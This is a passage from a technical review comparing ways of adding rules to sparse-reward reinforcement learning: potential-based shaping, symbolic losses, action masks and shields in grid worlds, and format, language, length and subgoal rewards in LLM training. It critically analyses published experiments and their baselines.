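|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | Raises its probability | No effect |
| Not recommended | 0.2 / 0.125 = 1.6 | No effect | Lowers its probability |

The term strengthens updates that agree with the rules and ignores those that contradict them, which the ordinary PPO loss still applies. But it can only amplify updates from experience the agent already has. Before the first success, the advantages contain no information about the goal, so the term can't lead the agent there, whereas an exploration bias can.

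The formula also makes the term pull a confident policy back towards random choice where the rules recommend nothing. In those states the reference policy gives every action a probability of 0.2, so if the agent has correctly learned to take one action with a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 4.5. Clipping cancels the term's effect when that action turns out better than expected, but when it turns out worse, as even a good action sometimes does, the term lowers its probability. At full weight, it does so about 4.5 times as strongly as the ordinary loss. The rules for DoorKey don't cover walking to the key or the door, so this could happen in many states. The pull disappears later in training, as the term's weight falls to zero.

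### Results for the PPO variants

Murari and colleagues compared both variants with plain PPO and with a baseline that received rule-based rewards. Besides DoorKey and OfficeWorld, they used WaterWorld, in which the agent is a ball that must touch moving coloured balls in the right order. They trained for 100 million steps on the hardest DoorKey grid.

| Task | H-PPO-Product | H-PPO-SymLoss | Rule-based rewards |
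|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8 × 8, one key | Learned quickly | Learned quickly | Learned quickly, but varied more |
| DoorKey 8 × 8, four keys | High return, fastest | Same return, more slowly | Zero return throughout |
| DoorKey 16 × 16, four keys | Near-optimal | Well below | Well below |
| OfficeWorld, coffee | Fastest | Slow start, slightly lower final return | Close behind the fastest |
| OfficeWorld, coffee and mail | Fastest start, then levelled off | Highest final return | Moderate, below SymLoss |
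| OfficeWorld, three rooms | Fastest start, lower final return | Highest final return | Moderate, below SymLoss |
| WaterWorld, one sequence | Learned easily | Learned easily | Learned easily |
| WaterWorld, two sequences | Highest return, close to 0.6 | Worse than plain PPO | Better than plain PPO |
| WaterWorld, three sequences | Only method with a higher return | Ineffective | Below H-PPO-Product |

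H-PPO-Product did better when the main difficulty was finding the goal. In the harder office errands, H-PPO-SymLoss started slowly but ended with a better policy. In the coffee-and-mail errand, H-PPO-Product levelled off at a return slightly above 0.65.

On the WaterWorld task with two sequences, the symbolic loss did worse than plain PPO. The rules cover only touching red and then green, while the task also requires touching blue and then cyan. Murari and colleagues suggest that changing the loss early in training may restrict exploration too much. The pull towards random choice may also have contributed, because the rules provide no guidance once the agent has touched red and green. They didn't test either explanation.

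They tested different weights for the symbolic term. A high constant weight often held back early exploration and led to a worse final policy. Low constant weights allowed more exploration but gave less guidance later. A weight that fell to zero worked best. H-PPO-Product, by contrast, sometimes benefited from keeping a small bias until the end. This improved stability and final returns in the largest DoorKey grids, the three-room patrol and the hardest WaterWorld task, but slightly reduced the return in the easiest office errand. Most of these differences were small.

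### What the reward baselines contained

The shaping baseline in the PPO experiments received a small bonus or penalty on each step, depending on whether the rules recommended the chosen action. It also received rewards for moving forward through an automaton built from the rules, and penalties for moving back. Because this isn't potential-based shaping, the baseline's return of zero with four keys is weaker evidence against shaping than it seems.

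The bonus for recommended actions can reward the agent for repeating an action that fails. The pickup rule applies only while the agent carries nothing, so a successful pickup ends the bonus. If the rule also applies whenever the key is in view, the agent can stand across the room and attempt a pickup on every step. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 640 steps, a bonus of 0.01 per attempt is worth about 1.0 at the start of the episode, while reaching the goal in 20 steps is worth about 0.8. The best policy for collecting the bonus would then be to keep attempting pickups from too far away to succeed.

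Murari and colleagues don't report the size of the bonus or how the baseline agent behaved, so this explanation is untested. But they describe the baseline as the weakest method with four keys, below plain PPO. The extra rewards therefore seem to have hurt performance in that setting, as a loop would. A potential of 1 for carrying the matching key and 0 otherwise would give no reward for a failed attempt, but neither paper reports testing one.

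The influence of the rules fell to zero by the end of training in both H-PPO variants, but Murari and colleagues describe no such schedule for the baseline's rewards. The baseline agent may therefore have had to cope with a misleading bonus throughout training.

Their results don't support a general case against added rewards either. In WaterWorld with two sequences, the same kind of baseline beat plain PPO, but H-PPO-SymLoss did not.

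The DQN baseline is harder to assess. Veronese and colleagues cite *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) for its design. That paper's method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), doesn't depend on extra rewards for intermediate steps. Like its successor CRM, QRM learns from every step for all machine states at once, but it keeps a separate set of Q-values for each state, or 13 sets in an office world with three tasks.

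Veronese and colleagues instead describe trying several rewards for the machine's transitions and keeping those that worked best on the easier tasks. They don't mention updates for the other machine states. If the baseline left these out, it lacked the main advantage of the method it was meant to represent. The PPO baseline couldn't easily have included them, because PPO learns from fresh experience produced by its own policy, while these counterfactual updates require a learner, such as DQN, that can use experience from any source.

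Their absence would probably matter more in OfficeWorld than in DoorKey. In the original office world, only the machine records whether the agent has coffee, so the agent can learn about both cases, with coffee and without, from the same walk to the office. In DoorKey, the key is a physical object. An agent without it can't open the door, whatever state the machine is in, so the agent learns little from imagining a different machine state.

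Toro Icarte and colleagues found a similar limit with a simulated running robot that had to pass a series of points in order and received a large reward only at the last. Counterfactual updates helped a little but unreliably, and the hierarchical learner, HRM, worked best. HRM might have been the stronger reward-machine baseline for DoorKey.

Cheng and colleagues' HuRL analysis, which both Verona papers cite, doesn't settle the matter either, because its bias term doesn't apply to ordinary shaping.

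### Seeds, tuning and shared authors

Veronese and colleagues used five seeds per method, and Murari and colleagues don't report how many they used. With five seeds, one method can easily have twice the average return of another by luck. Suppose each run either solves the task or earns nothing, and SR-DQN solves it in four of five runs while DQN solves it in two. If the methods were equally good, splitting the same ten runs at random would give SR-DQN at least four of the six successes about one time in four.

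SR-DQN came out ahead on four harder DoorKey grids and two office errands, so luck is a less likely explanation for the results as a whole. The exact size of its advantage on any one grid remains uncertain.

Tuning may have favoured the new methods. Both groups tuned the basic learner on easy tasks and kept most of its settings for the hard ones. This tests whether rules can replace retuning, but not how well a properly tuned DQN or PPO agent would do. The baseline's extra rewards in the DQN study had the same problem, because a reward that suits a task with one key may be too large or too small for a task with four.

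Veronese and colleagues chose SR-DQN's ρ and ε values by experiment. The ε settings they report for DoorKey were the best of those they tried on the 8 × 8 grid with four keys, one of the grids they used to compare the methods. They report no similar search for DQN on that grid.

Whether a baseline learns DoorKey at all can depend on entropy regularisation, a term that discourages the policy from becoming too certain too soon. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tested *Minigrid*'s 8 × 8 version, but with the whole grid visible. Without entropy regularisation, average success stayed below 1 percent at every network capacity tested. Murari and colleagues included the term but kept its weight fixed as the grids grew.

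Veronese and Meli co-wrote both Verona papers, and the second uses the same DoorKey rules and a similar design. It extends the idea to another algorithm but isn't an independent replication.

### Results from other groups

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write reward machines from task descriptions, then trained DQN on the sum of the task's reward and the machine's. On DoorKey grids of increasing size, with both fixed and random layouts, this agent earned more reward than plain DQN and DQN with a curiosity bonus. It was also the only agent to make progress in three harder MiniGrid tasks. Each result comes from three seeds.

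Two details of their design may explain the difference from the Verona baselines. First, the penalty for losing progress equals the reward for making it. In one of their tasks, the agent gets 0.1 for picking up a key and −0.1 for losing it, and the DoorKey machine has a similar pair. The two don't cancel exactly because of discounting, but at γ = 0.99, picking up and dropping the key forever would earn only about 0.05 in total, too little to compete with the goal. The agent also keeps its rewards when it finishes, so this isn't strictly potential-based shaping, but the matching penalty removes most of the incentive to loop.

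Second, the network receives a description of the current machine state, which identifies the next subgoal. Creus Castanver and colleagues tested how much this matters in another grid world, where one agent had to learn up to ten tasks at once. With the rewards alone, the agent learned several tasks but struggled because its input didn't identify the current subgoal. With the descriptions alone, performance fell quickly as they added tasks, but with both it stayed high.

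The size of the rewards still mattered. In simulated robot tasks, the first version of the machine led the robot to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, and a person had to rescale the rewards. The experiments didn't test an agent that chose its actions by following the same machine, or DoorKey grids with several keys, so they don't show which of the two approaches works better.

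*Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that advice about actions can help. The adviser was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text. In one method, the agent took Jev's suggestion whenever DQN would have taken a random action. In others, the agent imitated Jev or learned when to follow it. Such advice improved learning on several MiniGrid tasks within 10,000 steps, including some where plain DQN made no progress.

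Rewards for milestones did much worse. Ma and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 0.025 the first time it completed a selected milestone, such as obtaining the key, up to a total of 0.1 per episode. On the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid, agents had zero success after 20,000 steps, whether the milestones were selected by Jev, by a hand-written rule or at random. Versions with rewards for partial progress also ended at zero.

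This is weak evidence against shaping. Each result comes from one seed, and Murari and colleagues trained for 250 times as many steps on a grid of the same size. The two kinds of advice also contained different information. Jev solved the 8 × 8 grid on its own in all 50 test episodes when given a record of what it had seen, so it could usually name a useful next move. A milestone such as "obtain the key" doesn't indicate whether to turn left or walk forward.

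An agent may learn little from a milestone it can't yet reach. In earlier runs in Montezuma's Revenge, Jev selected "obtain the key" 481,153 times over three seeds, and the agents completed it twice.

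## An experiment that varies rule quality and point of entry together

The experiments so far either compared points of entry using mostly good advice, or damaged the advice but tested only a few ways of using it. Syed varied both the quality of the advice and its point of entry in one study. The advice was a knowledge graph, a set of facts written as triples such as (key, opens, door). A program generated the graph, so Syed could remove or falsify particular facts without changing the rest.

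### The graph, the potential and the mask

The triples that matter in DoorKey are (agent, can_pick, key), (key, opens, door) and (door, blocks, goal). The agent could receive the graph in one of three ways.

State features add numbers to the observation, such as whether the agent is carrying a key. Potential-based shaping uses Syed's view-based potential, which has an overall scale of 0.5:

Φ = 0.5 × (1 if carrying the key + 2 if an open door is in view + 1 if the goal is in view)

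Each term counts only if the graph contains the matching fact, which for the goal term is any path from "door" to "goal".

The action mask affects only "pick up" and "toggle". It removes one of these actions when two conditions hold:

- the graph contains some fact about what the action works on
- no fact states that it works on the object in front of the agent

If the key is the only object the graph lists as something the agent can pick up, the mask removes "pick up" unless the agent is facing the key. If the graph contains nothing about picking things up, the action is always available.

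The main learner was PPO, with 120,000 steps per run, and the second was tabular Q-learning on the agent's observations. Syed also tried DQN but dropped it because it failed in most runs even in an empty room. The test with shuffled graphs used 30 seeds, those with missing and false facts used 15, and the rest usually used 10.

### Correct and shuffled graphs

On the 5 × 5 DoorKey grid, PPO had an AUC of 0.39 without the graph and 0.43 with state features. Shaping raised it to 0.65 and masking to 0.69. Shaping solved the task in 29 of 30 runs, masking in 26, and plain PPO in 21.

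Syed then shuffled the graph by re-pairing the ends of its triples, which keeps the number of facts but makes most of them false. The AUC fell to 0.45 with shaping (p = 0.006) and 0.34 with masking (p = 0.0001). Shuffling removed about three-quarters of the gain from shaping and all of the gain from masking.

In another test, Syed kept between zero and three of the important facts, either correct or with a false ending. The AUC without a graph was again 0.39:

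| Facts kept | Shaping, correct | Shaping, false | Mask, correct | Mask, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Syed concludes that shaping harmlessly ignores incorrect knowledge, whereas a wrong graph is worse than none when it controls a mask.

### A false fact only switches the reward off

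The conclusion about shaping goes beyond what the experiment supports. To falsify a fact, Syed's program keeps the first two parts of the triple and replaces the last with a random entry, such as (key, opens, green). The potential then sets the door term to zero because (key, opens, door) is missing, but it never rewards the agent for anything green.

When all three facts are false, the potential is therefore zero unless the graph contains another path from "door" to "goal". The agent then trains on almost the same reward as plain PPO, so its AUC should be similar. The experiment shows that missing advice does no harm, but no agent in it had a potential that pointed the wrong way. In the flag maze, plans with imaginary flags produced such potentials, which did lasting harm.

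The shuffled graphs have the same limitation. Syed takes them as evidence that agents benefit from the content of the graph, not just from more frequent rewards. But shuffling also switches off most of the shaping terms, so these agents received few extra rewards. Separating the two explanations would require a potential that rewards something irrelevant.

In a test of misleading advice, the graph would determine which object earns the reward. If the graph contained the false rule that the blue key opens the red door, carrying the blue key would raise the potential. The 5 × 5 grid has only one key, so this test would need one of the harder variants.

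### Why the mask failed

For the mask, the same kind of false fact acts as a ban. The triple (agent, can_pick, green) is a fact about picking things up, and it doesn't mention the key, so the mask removes "pick up" when the agent faces the key. Syed measured how often this happened during random play. "Essential" actions are picking up the key when facing it, and toggling the door when facing it with the key:

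| Facts in the graph | Share of all actions removed | Share of essential actions removed |
|---|---|---|
| All three, correct | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Two | 21.9% | 28.6% |
| One | 17.8% | 53.3% |
| None | 14.3% | 81.6% |
| All three, false | 13.4% | 81.6% |

These figures suggest that a single fact caused most of the damage. With none of the three facts, the mask removes 14.3 percent of actions, or one of MiniGrid's seven. This would happen if the mask always removed "pick up", because the graph still lists other objects the agent can pick up, but never removed "toggle", because the graph no longer mentions opening doors.

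If the program chooses at random which facts to keep, the fact about the key is missing from two-thirds of graphs with one fact and one-third of graphs with two. The mask should then remove about 54 percent of essential actions with one fact and 27 percent with two, close to the measured 53.3 and 28.6. The intermediate AUC values for masking therefore probably average runs in which the agent could pick up the key with runs in which it never could.

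The failure thus depends on the design choice to ban whatever the graph doesn't list. Syed acknowledges that other mask rules may be less brittle.

### Soft masks

A policy network gives each action a score z, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a = e^z(a) / sum of e^z over all actions

A hard mask replaces the logit of a forbidden action with a very large negative number. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) explains that this makes the action's probability practically zero and stops training from changing its logit. A soft mask subtracts a moderate penalty from the logit. If seven actions have equal logits, a penalty of 3 lowers one action's probability from 14 percent to 0.8 percent. The agent can still try the action and learn to raise its logit. *VAM* (2026) draws the same distinction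 for reward penalties, where a finite penalty discourages an action and an infinite one rules it out.

Syed compared the two masks on the 5 × 5 grid:

| Facts in the graph | Solve rate, hard mask | Solve rate, soft mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Two | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| All three, correct | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| All three, false | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Syed defines the solve rate as the fraction of seeds that reach the goal, but with ten seeds that fraction can't be 0.45 or 0.67. These figures may be average success rates over test episodes.

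Softening the mask helped when the graph was incomplete, but bad advice was still harmful. Plain PPO, which gets no advice, had a solve rate of about 0.67 on this grid in another ten-seed test. The soft mask needed two of the three facts just to match that rate, and with false facts it did much worse. Syed didn't test a penalty that fades during training. Such a penalty would eventually make the essential actions as available as they are to plain PPO.

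### Results across tasks

The advantage of a correct graph depended on the task. These are AUC values for PPO over ten seeds:

| Task | No graph | State features | Mask | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, 5 × 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Gap in a lava wall | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| DoorKey, 6 × 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Unlock a door | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
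| Key and corridor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The graph made little difference in the first two tasks, which involve no keys or doors. Masking worked best in the other four. The low scores without a graph are partly due to the short training time, since Murari and colleagues' plain PPO learned to solve an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid within 5 million steps.

With a mask, the agent wastes fewer steps on pickups and toggles that do nothing. A mask can also keep the agent from learning to avoid an action that is rarely useful. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves that when a network learns to avoid an action in visited states where it is invalid, the action can also become less likely in unvisited states where it is valid. Without a mask, an agent that has learned that "pick up" usually fails may therefore be less likely to try it on the key.

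State features may have failed because they mostly repeated what the agent could already see. When Syed trained a neural network alongside the policy to encode the whole graph, the AUC on the 5 × 5 grid rose from 0.37 to 0.585, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and didn't carry over to the 6 × 6 grid. Ludlow (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, reports better results with an add-on network that supplies graph information to the agent. In some environments, agents with this add-on reached the same final reward in as little as a third of the steps, and they kept their advantage when half of the graph's nodes were missing.

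Syed also tested shaping and state features on records of 16,912 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis. Neither changed the estimated value of the learned treatment policy by more than a small fraction of the statistical uncertainty. This was a weak test because two of the five medical concepts the method relied on had no connections in the graph.

### Correct shaping with a table of Q-values

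With tabular Q-learning, correct shaping did serious damage. Masking raised this learner's AUC from 0.26 to 0.38 on the 5 × 5 grid, but shaping lowered it to 0.13. Syed then varied the scale of the potential, using five seeds. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Syed's potential, for an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps under the standard limit of 250:

| Scale | AUC | Solve rate | Total reward for the last step, door out of view | Same, open door in view |
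|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.07 | −1.07 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −1.07 | −3.07 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −3.07 | −7.07 |

Syed attributes the failure to noise. The shaping rewards are large compared with the task's reward and change whenever the agent's view changes. PPO averages over batches of experience and normalises its estimates, whereas a tabular learner updates its table after every step. Syed adds that scale can't fully explain the failure, because the solve rate stayed at zero even at a scale of 0.1.

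Wiewiora's equivalence makes the noise explanation doubtful. Syed's potential depends only on the observation, so the equivalence holds if the table has separate entries for observations with different potentials. In that case, variation in the shaping rewards adds no more noise than an unshaped agent would have if its values started at Φ. The problem must then lie in the starting values, unless some detail of the program breaks the equivalence.

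At the larger scales, those values are too high, because the potential next to the goal can exceed the reward for reaching it, which breaks the limit that Müller and Kudenko derive. At a scale of 0.5, the equivalent unshaped agent starts with Q-values of up to 2, although finishing is worth only about 0.93. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update lowers such an estimate by only about 0.1 percent while the estimates for neighbouring states are equally high. A table entry would need roughly 770 updates to fall from 2 to 0.93, so 120,000 steps are enough for only about 150 entries.

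The potential also falls along the correct route, even though the facts in the graph are correct. An open door counts only while it is in view, so the potential is higher when the agent stands in front of the door than after it has passed through. A potential based on the state of a reward machine would avoid this.

These problems don't clearly explain the result at a scale of 0.1, where the last step still earns a positive reward. Since the AUC was 0.32 but the final solve rate was zero, the agents must have reached the goal earlier in training and then stopped doing so. Syed lowered ε from 1 to 0.05 over the first 60 percent of training. Random actions may have taken the agents to the goal at first, and as those became rarer, the agents' own value estimates may have kept them near the open door. Training an unshaped agent whose value estimates start at Φ would test this. If it learned normally,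 the fault would lie in the implementation, for example in a table that doesn't record whether the agent has the key.

Despite this result, shaping can help tabular agents. Müller and colleagues' tabular agents benefited from potentials that rose with progress and stayed below the goal reward.

PPO can recover more easily from a badly scaled potential. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return V from each state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show what happens once the critic has learned the shaped values, V − Φ. The error that PPO uses to judge an action becomes:

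r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The potential cancels, so shaping affects PPO only while the critic is inaccurate. The critic can also correct its estimates for many similar observations at once, while a table has to correct each entry separately.

### Potentials that point towards a wall

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments provide the test of misleading advice that Syed's lack. They trained PPO on 9 × 9 grids divided by a line of wall or lava with one opening. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. One version measured the shortest walkable path. The other measured the straight line, which can draw an agent towards the obstacle instead of the opening. Each AUC below is an average over ten seeds:

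| Obstacle and field of view | No shaping | Shortest path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The path potential helped on the lava grids, where agents without shaping often failed to find the opening. The straight-line potential didn't help there, and it significantly slowed learning on the wall grid with the smaller view (p = 0.002). By the end of training on that wall grid, agents with the straight-line potential succeeded in 93 percent of test episodes, compared with 96 percent for agents without shaping, so the potential mainly caused a delay.

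The straight-line potential was more dangerous near lava. Because the potentials were negative and rose to zero when the episode ended, dying earned a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. With the 7 × 7 view, agents with the straight-line potential died in 53 percent of episodes during the first 500,000 steps, compared with 23 percent without shaping. The invariance theorem still applied, since reaching the goal earned the same total shaping reward as dying, and the task's reward as well.

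Even the correct path potential could prevent learning. On the wall grid with the 5 × 5 view, three of ten runs went in circles and never learned the task, while every run without shaping learned it. Waiting earned a small positive reward under this potential, but two of ten runs still got stuck when the potential was shifted to penalize waiting. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ when Φ depends on a position the agent can't see, but they didn't test this.

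### Shields and learned masks

Some masks encode only facts that the designer can prove. In a paint-shop scheduling problem, the mask in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) rules out storing an item in a full lane and enforces some provably optimal moves. Syed's mask is riskier because it removes actions just for not being listed as useful in the graph.

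A shield uses a model of the environment to remove only unsafe actions. In a grid with lava, it would stop the agent from stepping into the lava but not from picking up a key. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) says that a classical shield guarantees, assuming the model is correct, that the agent never reaches a bad state and that the shield never interferes with an agent that is already safe.

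Heck and colleagues prove that a shield can't keep both guarantees when some risk is acceptable. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has one fatal action, and the agent may die in at most half of all episodes. The agent may then take the fatal action in one room but not in both. Since the shield sees only the room the agent has entered, it has to block the fatal action in at least one of them, and so it interferes with acceptable agents that would take the fatal action only in that room.

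*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a MiniGrid environment and applies the shield as an action mask. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the relevant probabilities from data and allows for estimation error, so the shield becomes less restrictive as the model improves.

A shield based on a wrong assumption can fail as completely as Syed's mask. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) used a mine pump that must run after high water and stay off after methane. The designer assumed that high water and methane never occur together. With a fixed shield enforcing both rules, a DQN agent obeyed them throughout training but had a success rate of zero in deployment, where both conditions could occur at once.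 The paper's method detects the broken assumption, changes the rule to "run the pump after high water unless there is methane", and computes a new shield. This repair raised the success rate in deployment to 100 percent over ten seeds. Success here means obeying the repaired rules, regardless of reward.

Other methods learn the mask itself. In Han, Dastani and Wang's *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent learns which predicates are true from feedback on whether its moves broke a constraint, then removes actions whose preconditions aren't met. On a 5 × 5 Sudoku made of digit images, 2.5 percent of training episodes broke a rule, compared with 100 percent for plain PPO. Syed cites this method as a way to make masks less brittle, but it corrects only the grounding of the predicates. Han and colleagues assume that the rules are right and leave wrong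 rules to future work.

Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, reverse the default in Syed's mask by allowing every action that the evidence hasn't ruled out. After each attempt, the agent sees an exact score for whether the action was valid and uses it to infer the validity of related actions. They prove that the number of episodes lost to invalid actions can't exceed the number of independent features that determine validity. Under this default, "pick up" would stay available even if a fact about the key were missing, and the agent could find out that the action works.

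## Rule-based reward terms in language models and robots

Developers of large language models also add rules to a sparse reward. The model is the agent, each action is its next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete response. The reward is typically zero until the response ends (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). A program then compares the answer with the known solution or, if the response is code, runs it against tests. Many developers add terms that reward the model for using the right format, keeping to one language, being brief or completing subgoals.

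Most of these terms are plain bonuses or penalties, so the invariance theorem doesn't cover them. In a common set-up, a potential would have no effect at all. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage:

advantage = (reward of the response − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

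Developers usually set γ to 1 for language models. If the final potential is also zero, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(prompt) for every response in the group, and subtracting the group's average reward removes them. A rule can influence this kind of training only if it changes how complete responses compare with each other, and potential-based shaping does not change that.

Sometimes the developer wants that change. Answering in one language, for example, can be part of the goal, and a developer may accept some loss of accuracy for it. But a rule like "fetch the key first" is advice about reaching a goal, so it has failed if the agent reaches the goal less often.

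### Format rewards

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with two equally weighted reward rules. One rewarded correct answers, and the other rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between specified tags. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, but that rise alone doesn't show whether the format reward helped.

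*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a strict format rule. The standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the alternative gave −1 to any response that didn't put its final answer in a box. With the format rule, Llama-3.1-8B, which was poor at following the format, soon wrote much longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter. Without the format rule, the average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 for Llama and from 40.3 to 55.2 for Qwen.

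A group of eight responses shows how the penalty can reverse the lesson. Suppose one response is correct but has no box, one is wrong but has a box, and the other six are wrong and have no box:

| Response | Reward for correctness only | Advantage | Reward with format penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no box | 1 | +2.65 | −1 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, with box | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +2.65 |
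| Six wrong, no box | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.38 |

With the penalty, GRPO makes the correct response less likely and the wrong one more likely. If the developer adds 1 for correctness and 1 for format, weighting them equally as DeepSeek did, both responses score 1 and become more likely. So the experiment is evidence against a harsh penalty on models that often break the format, but weaker evidence against format bonuses in general. Zeng and colleagues also saw responses grow longer without becoming more accurate when they trained Mistral-7B without a format rule on problems that were too hard for it. The penalty may have caused the collapse in the same way, by making positive rewards rare.

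A separate format reward may also be unnecessary. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), the reward program read only the text between two answer tags and gave a reward of 1 if it exactly matched the reference answer. The model quickly learned the format because a correct answer outside the tags received no reward. This worked partly because the untrained model already followed the format in many of its responses.

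### Language and length

DeepSeek's R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. If a correct answer is worth 1, raising that proportion from 0.8 to 1 adds as much reward as raising the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. With that rise, the model could gain reward overall even if its accuracy fell from 60 to 45 percent.

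The loss in performance was much smaller in DeepSeek's test, which compared training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the reasoning easier to read.

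Length rules are more likely to interfere with learning. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare the lengths of all sampled responses to the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

A correct response gets λ on top of its ordinary reward, but a wrong one gets λ only if λ is negative, so a wrong response never gets a bonus for being short. If the responses range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, the shortest gets 0.5 if correct and 0 if wrong, while the longest gets −0.5 either way. In preliminary experiments, this penalty could slow early training, so Du and colleagues trained without it at first and switched it on later at a constant strength.

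Other developers had worse results. *Kevin* (2025) reports using the same penalty with a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote programs for graphics processors. After ten training steps, the model no longer wrote out its reasoning, and its reward collapsed. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance.

One reason is that GRPO can magnify a small penalty. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 1,100, and the reward for a correct response is 1 minus 0.0001 per token. The rewards are then 0.90 and 0.89. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been right and half wrong. On problems it can already solve, the model then learns only about length.

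A strict length limit can also make the reward sparser. In *DLER* (2025), all 16 responses to many prompts earned zero, mainly because they were too long. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, since every advantage is zero. *DLER* discarded these prompts, along with those where every response succeeded, and sampled others to replace them. The model's responses became much shorter at first, then lengthened until they used the full allowance.

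Penalties on particular steps or words can be more precise than penalties on total length. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares a penalty on total length with one that mainly discourages steps that contribute little to the answer. Both shortened responses, but the penalty on total length left accuracy noticeably lower. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with a reduced reward for correct answers that contained words such as "wait" and "actually", which tend to mark reasoning aloud. Its mathematics responses averaged 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell proportionally less, from 0.75 to 0.21, which suggests that much of the drop came from shorter responses. Neither figure shows whether the model still checked its work, because it could do so without those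 words.

### Dense, sparse and staged rewards in TravelPlanner

Subgoal rewards are closer to the plans and reward machines of the grid worlds. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the reward in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent uses six tools to search for flights, restaurants, accommodation and other information, then writes an itinerary. Another language model converts the itinerary into a structured form, and a program checks it against two sets of rules. The "commonsense" rules include visiting cities in a reasonable order and not repeating restaurants. The "hard constraints" are the user's requirements, such as a budget or a private room.

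Each set gives two scores, the share of rules satisfied and a score of 1 or 0 for whether the plan satisfies them all. The plan succeeds only if it satisfies every rule in both sets. The four rewards were:

- dense: the sum of both shares, both all-or-nothing scores and the success score
- semi-sparse: the sum of the two all-or-nothing scores and the success score
- success only: 1 for a successful plan, otherwise 0
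- staged: the dense reward for two passes through the training data, the semi-sparse reward for two, and success only for the last

The dense reward can favour a plan that never succeeds. A safe itinerary that follows every commonsense rule but meets only four-fifths of the user's requirements scores 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8. A more ambitious approach averages 2.6 if it succeeds 40 percent of the time, scoring 5, and otherwise satisfies half the commonsense rules and half the requirements, scoring 1.

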